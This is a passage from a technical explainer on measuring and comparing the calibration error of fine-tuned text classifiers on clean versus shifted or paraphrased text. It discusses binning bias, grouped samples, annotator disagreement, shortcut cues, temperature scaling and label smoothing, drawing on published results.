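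Using more bins averages away less of the miscalibration, but it leaves fewer examples in each bin, which makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size but also depends on the distribution of confidence and on the miscalibration itself, so the usual choice of 15 has no particular justification. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias for equal-width and equal-mass bins, and the number of bins that minimises those bounds.

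Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length. With two classes and 15 bins, the seven lowest are always empty because confidence can't fall below 50%. If a fine-tuned classifier is over 93% confident in most of its labels, most texts land in the top bin, which doesn't separate 94% confidence from 99.9%. The few remaining texts are spread over the other bins. In a bin with five texts and a true accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.18, so that bin can easily set the maximum error by itself.

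Equal-count bins each hold the same number of texts, so they cover a narrow range of confidence where texts are common and a wide range where texts are rare. This makes the noise more even across bins, though the lowest bin may stretch from 50% to 85%. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins, and the difference was largest for classifiers whose confidence was heavily skewed towards 100%. The sample-size results for the debiased estimator also assume that every bin has at least half the average number of texts per bin, which is often not true of equal-width bins.

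Some measures avoid bins. One is *ESD* (Yoon, Tee and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for training and tested on models including BERT and RoBERTa. For each text, ESD adds up outcome minus confidence over all the texts with confidence no higher than that text's, divides by the number of other texts, and squares the result. It then averages the squares and subtracts a variance term, for the same reason as in the debiased estimator. Its values aren't comparable with ECE because they are on a different scale.

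### Comparing clean and perturbed text

Measured ECE can be higher on perturbed texts than on clean ones only because there are fewer perturbed texts. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on both, the table above gives an expected L1 error of 0.007 for 30,000 clean texts and 0.071 for 300 perturbed ones. Using 300 texts from each set removes this false rise.

Equal sample sizes don't remove all of the distortion, because the bias depends on the true error. For example, suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.95 in every bin on both sets, but its accuracy falls from 0.95 on clean text to 0.80 on perturbed text. With 15 bins of 20 texts each, the expected L1 error is 0.036 on the clean set and 0.151 on the perturbed one. The measured error therefore rises by 0.115 on average, while the true error rises by 0.15. Small samples can make a real rise look too small, as well as produce an apparent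 rise where there is none. The debiased squared error is safer for this comparison.

The binning rule should be the same for both sets. Equal-count bins with separate boundaries for each set keep the noise comparable, and they suit comparing the sets' overall calibration errors. But a researcher needs the same boundaries for both sets to find out whether predictions made at 90% confidence became less accurate.

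A researcher can also estimate what ECE a calibrated classifier would have scored. This involves keeping the real confidence values, randomly marking each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computing ECE with the same bins. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of ECE values. If the real ECE lies inside that range, it is not clear evidence of miscalibration.

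### Groups of paraphrases

Audits of reworded text often use several edits of each source text. With ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 reviews there are 10,000 test texts, but a classifier that misreads a review will probably misread several of its paraphrases. A standard formula, used in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives the factor by which this inflates the variance of an average:

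$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the mean group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 10,000 paraphrases carry about as much information as 1,800 independent texts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error of a language model's accuracy changes when related questions are treated as groups. One of his tests, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and these translations are fairly similar to paraphrases. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62 points. By the design-effect formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage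 tripled the standard error.

Grouping also makes the bias correction inaccurate. Paraphrases of one review tend to get similar confidence and fall in the same bin. The binomial formula then underestimates the variance because it assumes independent outcomes. In an extreme case, a bin of 20 texts holds ten paraphrases each of just two reviews. A simple remedy is to sample one paraphrase per review at random, compute the calibration error, and average the results over many such samples. The texts in each sample are independent, and each sample is the same size as the clean set.

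The bootstrap produces confidence intervals by redrawing the test data with replacement many times and recomputing the result each time. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of how well language models explain their own answers, had multiple edits of each example, so it redrew whole original examples and kept all the edits of each together. In a calibration audit, each redrawn review should likewise include its clean version and all its paraphrases, so that the comparison stays paired.

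Any step fitted on the test data also needs repeating in every resample. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends refitting a recalibration step each time unless it was fitted on separate data. The resulting intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test texts and leave out the variation from retraining the classifier with a different random seed.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) shows that bootstrap intervals also miss the true error too often, especially for well-calibrated models. The observed gaps already contain sampling noise, and each resample adds more. In the 300-text example, the true L1 error is 0, the plug-in estimate averages 0.07, and the resamples average about 0.10. Debiasing the resamples corrects only for the noise that resampling adds. The paper derives an interval for the L2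 error that can include zero, but it assumes independent texts, so an auditor should use it with one paraphrase per review.

The signed difference, mean confidence minus accuracy, avoids most of this trouble because it is an ordinary average with no upward bias. For each review, a researcher can average confidence minus outcome over the paraphrases and subtract the same quantity for the clean version. The mean of these differences is the change in overconfidence, and Miller's paired formula gives its standard error from the spread between reviews. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of reviews. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items, and an audit of 50 reviews is below that limit even with 40 paraphrases of each.

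### When annotators disagree

Everything above assumes the reference labels are correct. But people disagree about how to label many texts, and a majority-vote label doesn't record that disagreement. Suppose that for every review in a set, 60 of 100 annotators choose "positive" and 40 choose "neutral". A classifier that predicts "positive" with 60% confidence always matches the majority label, so its ordinary ECE is 40 points, all from underconfidence. Yet it is perfectly calibrated against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. A classifier that predicts "positive" with 99% confidence has an error of only 1 point against the majority label, but is 39 points overconfident against a randomly chosen annotator's label.

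Dogah (2026) tested this in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, a single-author preprint, using ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from the SNLI and MNLI datasets with 100 human judgments per pair. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human votes on half of ChaosNLI, and compared them on the other half. In the table, ECE uses the majority label, while the Brier score compares the classifier's probabilities with the full distribution of votes.

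| Model and source | Accuracy | ECE, single-label $T$ | ECE, human-vote $T$ | Brier, single-label $T$ | Brier, human-vote $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.748 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.712 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 0.534 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.041 | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.531 | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.284 | 0.165 |
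| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.523 | 0.149 | 0.054 | 0.232 | 0.158 |

The two standards conflict in the first row, where the human-vote temperature brought DistilBERT's probabilities closer to the human votes but raised its ECE from 0.091 to 0.130. In the other five rows it improved both measures, which would be surprising if only the kind of label had changed. The improvement is probably because the texts changed too. The single-label temperature was fitted on ordinary validation pairs, whereas the human-vote temperature was fitted on ChaosNLI, whose pairs are unusually ambiguous. Fitting a third temperature to majority labels on the same half of ChaosNLI would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the texts.

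Dogah also reports that the Brier gap between the two temperatures grows with model size on the SNLI pairs, from 0.045 to 0.053. The evidence for this trend is weak because accuracy falls from 75% to 53% over the same three models, and the order reverses on the MNLI pairs.

Human votes add their own sampling noise. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a review positive, the share among three annotators is typically off by 28 percentage points, compared with 5 among 100 annotators. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021), which studies disagreement between medical experts, shows that treating a few votes as the true distribution makes even a perfect classifier look wrong. The paper's correction again subtracts an estimated variance, this time for each item, and needs at least two labels per item. An audit of paraphrases therefore needs several votes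 on each edited text too, because rewording can make a text more ambiguous even if the majority label stays the same.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a comparison of calibration on clean and perturbed text should state:

- the number of source texts, the number of edits of each, and the number of clean texts
- the calibration norm, the number and type of bins, and the size of the smallest bin
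- accuracy and mean confidence on both sets
- whether the estimate is plug-in or debiased, and what a perfectly calibrated classifier would score on the same confidence values
- an interval for the change, with whole groups of edits resampled together
- which texts served to fit any temperature
- how many people labelled each text, and whether anyone relabelled the edited versions

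## Why calibration on clean text does not carry over

Calibration depends on the source of the text as well as the classifier, so even a superficial change to the text can make it worse. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a fine-tuned classifier whose calibration error rose from 0.056 to 0.202 when the same texts were written in capital letters.

### Confidence has to fall as far as accuracy

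Treat a whole test set as one group, with mean confidence $C$, accuracy $A$ and overall gap $G = C - A$. The change in the gap between clean and shifted text is

$$\Delta G = (C_{\text{shifted}} - A_{\text{shifted}}) - (C_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}}) = \Delta C - \Delta A$$

A classifier therefore becomes more overconfident when its confidence falls by less than its accuracy. In the earlier example with clean and perturbed reviews, mean confidence fell by 0.025, from 0.910 to 0.885, while accuracy fell by 0.164, from 0.899 to 0.735. The gap between them grew by 0.139, from 0.011 to 0.150. Some loss of accuracy is expected on unfamiliar text, but it is harder to explain why confidence doesn't fall by the same amount.

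A drop in accuracy on its own says little about calibration. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, derive a lower bound on the L1 error after a shift:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_1^{\text{shifted}} \ge |\Delta A| - |\Delta C| - |G_{\text{clean}}|$$

For the reviews, the bound is 0.164 − 0.025 − 0.011 = 0.128, a little under the true 0.150. But the bound can be zero even when a classifier is badly miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 60% confidence to half its texts and 90% to the other half, and is calibrated on clean data. After a shift, the two groups swap accuracies. Mean confidence and mean accuracy are both still 75%, but each group's confidence is now 30 points away from its accuracy. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a similar reversal that produces a calibration error of 0.5.

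The experiments concern language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Across 448 transfers between subject areas, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and how badly a recalibration carried over was only 0.25 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09.

### A cue that stops working

*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical internet forum where civil posts are usually grammatical and toxic ones contain mistakes. A toxicity classifier trained on the forum could use grammar as a shortcut. Someone then uses it to filter the output of a language model, which writes grammatical sentences whether or not they are toxic.

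Suppose the grammar cue agrees with the correct label in 95% of the forum posts and 60% of the language model's texts, and the classifier always predicts the label the cue indicates, with 95% confidence.

| Text | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Language model's output | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.35 |

All the predictions are in one bin, so the L1, L2 and maximum errors all rise from 0 to 0.35. The three errors would differ if the classifier used the cue on only some texts. If it used the cue on 40% of them, and was calibrated on the rest at other confidence levels, the errors would be 0.14, 0.22 and 0.35 respectively.

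Ordinary training produces exactly this behaviour. If the classifier follows the cue with confidence $p$, its average cross-entropy on the forum is

$$-0.95\log p - 0.05\log(1-p)$$

The minimum is where $0.95/p = 0.05/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.95$. The zero calibration error on forum posts is therefore real, and testing on more of them wouldn't reveal the problem. Temperature scaling fitted on forum posts wouldn't correct it either, because the best temperature is 1 for those posts and about 7.3 for the new texts. If the cue agreed with only 30% of the new labels, no temperature would calibrate the classifier, since confidence can't fall below 50% with two classes. A shift can also strengthen a cue, and at 99% agreement the classifier would be underconfident by 4 percentage points.

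This can happen without any change in how people label texts. Zheng and colleagues define a text environment, such as Reddit posts or tweets, as a source with its own distribution of texts $p_e(x)$ but the same labelling rule $p^*(y \mid x)$ as every other source. A reader would give a sentence the same label whether it appeared on the forum or in the language model's output. But the classifier in the example uses only the grammar of each text, and the share of grammatical texts that are toxic depends on the source.

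Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, measured how often fine-tuned classifiers combine low calibration error with this kind of shortcut. They fine-tuned five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification datasets and averaged five runs of each. For every prediction, they found the three words or word pieces that most influenced the output. They counted the prediction as shortcut-based if these were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted class in the dataset.

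On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, and 92% to 97% of their predictions counted as shortcut-based. One model classified a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news. On the Hate dataset of tweets, the share of shortcut-based predictions was almost the same, at 92% to 95%, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference in ECE to whether the shortcuts happened to give the right answer.

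The AG News result supports the argument above, though the study defines shortcuts broadly. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut for predicting a positive review, even though the word is a legitimate sign of sentiment. The study also had no shifted test set, so it couldn't show whether calibration failed when the cues changed. Its more general claim, that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, is shaky because on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the largest ECE (0.39).

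The ECE figures for their two-class datasets may also be unreliable. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90% or more, but an ECE of 0.44 to 0.47. A classifier this accurate could only have an ECE that high if it were close to 50% confident in nearly everything it got right. The ECE would also be about this high if it were calculated by comparing accuracy with the positive-class probability instead of with confidence, because half the texts would have a probability near 0 and an accuracy above 90%. Hate is a two-class dataset too, so the contrast with AG News may be partly an artefact of how ECE was calculated.

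### Large logits and small reactions

Confidence can also stay high in a classifier that doesn't depend on any single cue. The output layer compares the vector for a text, $x$, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. Leaving out a constant term, the logit is

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the text's vector, known as the feature norm, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Stretching $x$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor. It leaves the predicted class alone and raises confidence, just as a lower temperature would.

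Training encourages long vectors, because lengthening the vector of a correctly classified text raises confidence and so lowers the cross-entropy loss. Misclassified texts have the opposite effect, because lengthening their vectors raises the loss, but few training texts may still be misclassified after several passes through the data.

When a text's vector is long, confidence responds less to changes in the vector's direction. For example, rewording the text could turn the vector enough to halve the difference between the two logits without changing the vector's length.

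| Relative length | Logit difference, original | Logit difference, reworded | Confidence, original | Confidence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 99.97% | 98% |

The vectors turn by the same amount in all three rows, but confidence falls by 15 points for the shortest vectors (first row) and by less than 2 for the longest (last row). If accuracy falls by 15 points in every row, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 13 points for the longest vectors and hardly at all for the shortest.

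This would matter less if vectors became shorter on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence on this comes from images. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, trained an ordinary network on small photographs in 100 classes and tested it throughout training on clean and noisy versions. Accuracy was lower on the noisy images, but the vectors were on average about as long as on clean ones. The noise did change the angles, and it changed them more as training went on. Calibration error grew fastest while the vectors were getting longer and the angles were changing slowly.

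The correlation between vector length and ECE was positive in four networks and for three kinds of image damage. But correlations during training are weak evidence of a cause, because many things increase together. Length also does respond to some changes in the input. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, length separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 90%.

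Tian and colleagues provide better support with a modified output layer that splits the vector's length into a fixed part and a part that varies with the image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their network had an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.153 for an ordinary network, and its accuracy was about 2 points higher. Their method also adjusts the fixed part after training and further reduces confidence for images with short vectors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new layer.

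Logits that grow beyond what accuracy justifies may be less of a problem in text classifiers. Fine-tuning often lasts only about three passes over the training data, and the best temperatures that Desai and Durrett found on clean data were at most 1.39, so the logits were not much too large. This evidence does not show how text vectors change when the text is reworded.

### Starting out underconfident

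A classifier that is underconfident on clean text can look better calibrated after a shift. Suppose it is underconfident by $u$ at every level of confidence, and the shift adds $s = \Delta C - \Delta A$ to each gap between confidence and accuracy. Its L1 error goes from $u$ to $|s - u|$, which is lower when $s$ is between 0 and $2u$.

For example, let $u$ be 0.10. A shift of 0.08 reduces the error to 0.02, while a shift of 0.25 raises it to 0.15. If a classifier starts out overconfident by 0.02, the 0.08 shift raises its error to 0.10. The 0.08 shift moves both classifiers towards overconfidence by the same amount, and the first appears to improve only because its accuracy falls towards its confidence.

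Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They compared three older networks with three recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT, an older network, had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

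They then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by the same procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the recent networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. It also fell in the recent networks and rose in the older ones when images were artificially degraded, for example with blur or fog. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both generations, but by less in the recent networks, so their advantage came from a smaller shift as well as from the buffer. The results on ImageNet-A are less informative because its creators chose images that ResNet-50, one of the older networks in the comparison, gets wrong.

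Correcting underconfidence on clean data removes the buffer it provides against overconfidence under shift. The correction requires a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every later input. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but at the two highest levels of image damage, it left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than without correction. In other cases, a temperature fitted on clean data barely changes ECE under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests classifiers for satellite images, reports an ECE under heavy cloud of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

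The newer designs do not provide this buffer by themselves. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, and calibration error again rose with the error rate in all four. The researchers suggest that pretraining on huge numbers of similar images had protected the recent networks on ImageNet. A fine-tuned text classifier may be closer to the skin classifiers, since it also learns a specialised task from a fairly small labelled set. Label smoothing, which lowers confidence, is one way to give it a buffer.

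### Edits that change nothing in the output

A meaning-preserving edit can't affect calibration if the predicted class and its probability stay the same for every text. The correct label also stays the same, so each prediction is right after the edit exactly when it was right before. Every text therefore stays in its confidence bin, and each bin keeps its share of texts, mean confidence and accuracy. The L1, L2 and maximum calibration errors depend only on these numbers, so they don't change either. For class-wise error, the probabilities of all classes must stay the same. Each text must also have the same number of edited versions, because texts with more versions would otherwise count for more.

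Real classifiers usually react a little. Let $d$ be the average size of the change in confidence from an edit, and $f$ the share of texts whose predicted class changes. Then

$$|\Delta G| \le d + f$$

Edits can't change average confidence by more than the average size of the individual changes, and they can change accuracy only where they change the predicted class. If edits move confidence by 0.01 on average and change 3% of the predicted classes, the gap between average confidence and accuracy moves by at most 0.04. An auditor can calculate this bound without labels, as long as the edits preserve the meaning. The bound covers only the overall gap, so overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another could both still grow.

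However, an invariant classifier can still be miscalibrated. A classifier that is 80% accurate and always 100% confident has a calibration error of 0.2 under every norm. If it gives every paraphrase the same output as the original text, its calibration error on the paraphrases is also 0.2. Training with paraphrases could therefore make a classifier perfectly consistent without improving its calibration.

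A classifier can be calibrated without giving a text and its paraphrase the same confidence. Suppose a classifier has 90% confidence on a set of original reviews and 70% on clumsy paraphrases of them, and its accuracy matches those rates. It is calibrated on both sets, and its lower confidence is a useful warning that the paraphrases are harder. Forcing the confidence back up to 90% without improving the accuracy would create a 20-point gap between the two.

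### When calibration would transfer

When the subject or domain changes, there are no matching pairs of texts to compare, so the condition has to apply to groups of predictions. Calibration carries over from one source to another if predictions made with the same confidence are equally accurate in both. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, study a version of this condition for binary classifiers. They call a classifier invariant if texts with the same score have the same share of positive labels in every environment. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant, and that any invariant classifier has a single score adjustment that calibrates it in all of them.

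A classifier calibrated on pooled data can become miscalibrated when the mix of sources changes. Wald and colleagues give the example of patients with a predicted probability of illness of 0.9, of whom 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. If the hospitals contribute equally many of these patients, 90% are ill overall and the calibration error is zero. But if 80% of later patients with this prediction come from the first hospital, only 87% will be ill, and the prediction will be 3 percentage points too high. The same can happen with text from different sources, such as film and hotel reviews or two dialects.

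If the share had been 90% at each hospital, it would also be 90% in any mixture of the two. A classifier that is calibrated within every subgroup therefore stays calibrated when the subgroups' proportions change. This requires knowing which subgroups' proportions may change and collecting enough labels in each.

Calibration is harder to maintain in a new environment that isn't a mixture of the old ones. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 95% of texts from one environment and 80% from another. A classifier that follows the cue with a single level of confidence can't be calibrated on both, so requiring calibration on both reveals its reliance on the cue. If the cue agreed with the label in 95% of texts from both environments, the classifier could meet that requirement while still relying on the cue.

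Wald and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers whose features follow a normal distribution within each class. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features, and the environments differ enough, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is then calibrated in all other environments of the same kind. They present the theorem as motivation for their methods and don't claim that it covers neural networks. A large network can be calibrated on two sources and still rely on the cue. If it can identify the source from the text, it can use the cue with 95% confidence in one and 80% in the other, but its calibration fails in a third.

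Their text experiment used a BERT classifier of toxic comments, with demographic groups as the environments. Accuracy across the groups was 63.7% after ordinary training and 80.4% after further training that penalised calibration error in each group separately. But simple recalibration on the pooled data raised it to 77.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on treating the groups separately. This kind of recalibration can change labels by moving scores across the 50% threshold. The comparison measures accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that calibration transfers.

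If only the proportions of different kinds of text change and the labelling rule stays fixed, a researcher can in principle weight each source text by how much more common it is in the target. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights reproduce the target loss, provided every kind of target text also occurs in the source. Their data did not meet this condition. A simple word-based classifier could usually tell the source and target questions apart perfectly, and weighting left the average Brier score at 0.362.

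A different correction applies when only the class shares change, for instance because harmful messages become more common but look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a correction for two classes, which amounts to multiplying the classifier's odds by a constant. With $\pi$ as the share of positive texts and $\hat p$ as the classifier's probability for that class, it is

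$$\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}}{1-\hat p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}\,(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}\,(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}$$

If the share of harmful messages rises from 20% to 35%, the constant is 2.15, and a harm score of 0.50 becomes 0.68. This type of correction can make scores less accurate when its assumption is false. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers between subject areas, a version that estimated the new share from unlabelled scores made the Brier score worse 49% of the time.

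Without such an assumption, no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled text alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical targets, each made up of copies of the same text. In one, 25% of the copies are positive, and in the other, 75% are. The unlabelled data are identical, so any method must give the same probability for both targets and will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

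A few labels from the target help, though perhaps less than the paper's headline comparison implies. Afrin and Shihab report that temperature scaling with 16 target labels made the Brier score worse in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source. Platt scaling adjusts an intercept as well as a slope, so this comparison changes both the method and the data. Temperature scaling fitted on the source made the score worse in 13% of transfers, and the confidence intervals for 9% and 13% overlap almost completely. Target labels helped Platt scaling more clearly, reducing its rate from 34% to 12%. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so only the averages across transfers mean much.

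## Tests on other datasets

Researchers test calibration under a real shift by fine-tuning a classifier on one dataset and evaluating it on another with the same task and classes. Both datasets are labeled, so they can compute ordinary ECE on each. Desai and Durrett ran an early test of this kind on BERT and RoBERTa, and later researchers have reused their datasets and splits.

### BERT and RoBERTa on three pairs of datasets

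The first task was natural language inference, the same judgement about sentence pairs as in Dogah's test. Desai and Durrett trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which has the same three classes but covers several domains. The second task was paraphrase detection. They trained on pairs of questions from Quora (QQP) and used pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB) for the shifted test. In the third task, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. They trained on SWAG and used HellaSWAG for the shifted test, a similar dataset designed to be hard for pretrained models.

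They fine-tuned each model five times from different random starts, for at most three passes through the data, and computed the L1 error with 10 bins. The table gives the averages, with ECE in percentage points.

| Training set / shifted set | Model | Accuracy, training set | Accuracy, shifted set | ECE, training set | ECE, shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI / MNLI | BERT | 90.04 | 73.52 | 2.54 | 7.03 |
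| SNLI / MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.23 | 78.79 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| QQP / TwitterPPDB | BERT | 90.27 | 87.63 | 2.71 | 8.51 |
| QQP / TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 91.11 | 86.72 | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| SWAG / HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.40 | 34.48 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| SWAG / HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.45 | 41.68 | 1.76 | 11.93 |

"Training set" here means held-out text from the same dataset. ECE rose in all six rows, but it didn't always rise more where accuracy fell more. RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on MNLI and its ECE rose by 1.7, while on the tweets it lost only 4 points and its ECE rose by 7.2.

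Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the L1 error, so the table also puts bounds on mean confidence. RoBERTa's was at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on the unfamiliar HellaSWAG questions. This is a large drop of at least 27 points, while accuracy fell by 41. If RoBERTa was overconfident at every confidence level on the tweets, its mean confidence there was 96.3%, which is higher on these unfamiliar pairs than on the familiar Quora questions, where it was at most 93.4%.

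Desai and Durrett based their optimistic main conclusion on a comparison with two older models that weren't pretrained. ESIM, with 4 million weights, had an ECE of 12.78 on MNLI, 3.5 times RoBERTa's. The smaller model, with 382,000 weights, had an ECE of 40.37 on HellaSWAG. But on the tweets, ESIM's ECE was 8.38, slightly lower than either pretrained model's, so pretraining didn't improve calibration on every shift.

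### Where a temperature carries over

For temperature scaling, Desai and Durrett tried values of $T$ from 0.01 to 5 on development data from the training dataset and compared the calibration errors. They then applied the chosen $T$ to both test sets. The next table has the results for RoBERTa, along with those for label smoothing.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With temperature from the training dataset | With label smoothing |
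|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| MNLI | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling left little or no measurable miscalibration. The ECE of 0.84 that remained on SNLI is not evidence of miscalibration, because with 4,923 pairs, sampling noise alone can give a perfectly calibrated classifier of this accuracy an ECE of up to roughly 0.9.

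The temperature fitted on SNLI also worked on MNLI, but the one fitted on SWAG did almost nothing on HellaSWAG. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the SNLI value was nearly right for MNLI. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG. BERT's best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which raises confidence very slightly, so using it on HellaSWAG increased ECE from 12.62 to 12.83.

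(The exact HellaSWAG temperatures deserve some suspicion. Desai and Durrett give 3.61 for BERT, but their appendix reports an ECE of only 2.24 on the development half of HellaSWAG without any temperature. If they fitted 3.61 on that half, the two figures are hard to reconcile.)

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the finished model. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a probability of 100% for the correct class. With smoothing, the correct class has a target of $1-\alpha$, and the other $K-1$ classes share the remaining $\alpha$ equally:

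$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}} = -(1-\alpha)\log p_y - \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

Desai and Durrett used $\alpha = 0.1$, so with three classes the targets are 90%, 5% and 5%. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets, so predicting 99% for the correct class is now worse than predicting 90%.

This makes a classifier underconfident on familiar text by an amount that is easy to work out. Take all the texts on which a classifier's predicted class is right with frequency $a$. The probability that minimises the smoothed loss for that class is $a(1-\alpha) + (1-a)\frac{\alpha}{K-1}$, which gives a calibration gap of

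$$-\alpha\,\frac{Ka-1}{K-1}$$

The gap is −10 points where the classifier is always right and zero where it does no better than guessing. It is linear in $a$, so substituting the overall accuracy for $a$ gives the average gap. With RoBERTa's accuracy after ordinary training, the formula predicts underconfidence of 8.7 points on SNLI, 8.2 on QQP and 7.7 on SWAG. The measured errors were 6.38, 6.11 and 8.81, respectively. Most of the in-domain calibration error is therefore what minimizing the loss would produce.

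On HellaSWAG the same training cut RoBERTa's ECE from 11.93 to 2.14. The underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence there, but the formula would lower mean confidence by less than 4 points, and ECE fell by nearly 10. Smoothing probably also made the model's confidence more sensitive to unfamiliar questions. With four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by $\ln 27$, or 3.3, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the difference grows. A smaller difference makes it easier for a change in the input to lower confidence. Higher accuracy may also have contributed, but Desai and Durrett don't report accuracy for the smoothed models.

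Whether label smoothing is worth using depends on how much unfamiliar text the classifier receives. If RoBERTa's ECEs on familiar questions and on HellaSWAG are weighted by their share of traffic, ordinary training has the lower average until about 42% of the questions resemble HellaSWAG. Under the milder shift from SNLI to MNLI, smoothing leaves RoBERTa worse calibrated than ordinary training does on both datasets. But it lowered BERT's ECE on MNLI from 7.03 to 3.74, because BERT was more overconfident to begin with.

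In Desai and Durrett's results, temperature scaling after label smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 8.81 to 11.40. It should have reduced this in-domain error, since a $T$ below 1 raises confidence and can correct the underconfidence left by smoothing. A search for the lowest calibration error could have kept $T = 1$, so $T$ may have been chosen by another criterion, perhaps fit to the smoothed labels. Successful scaling would also have raised confidence on HellaSWAG, where smoothing's lower confidence had guarded against overconfidence.

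### Several changes at once

Switching datasets changes the wording, subject, difficulty and labelling at once, so a rise in ECE is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

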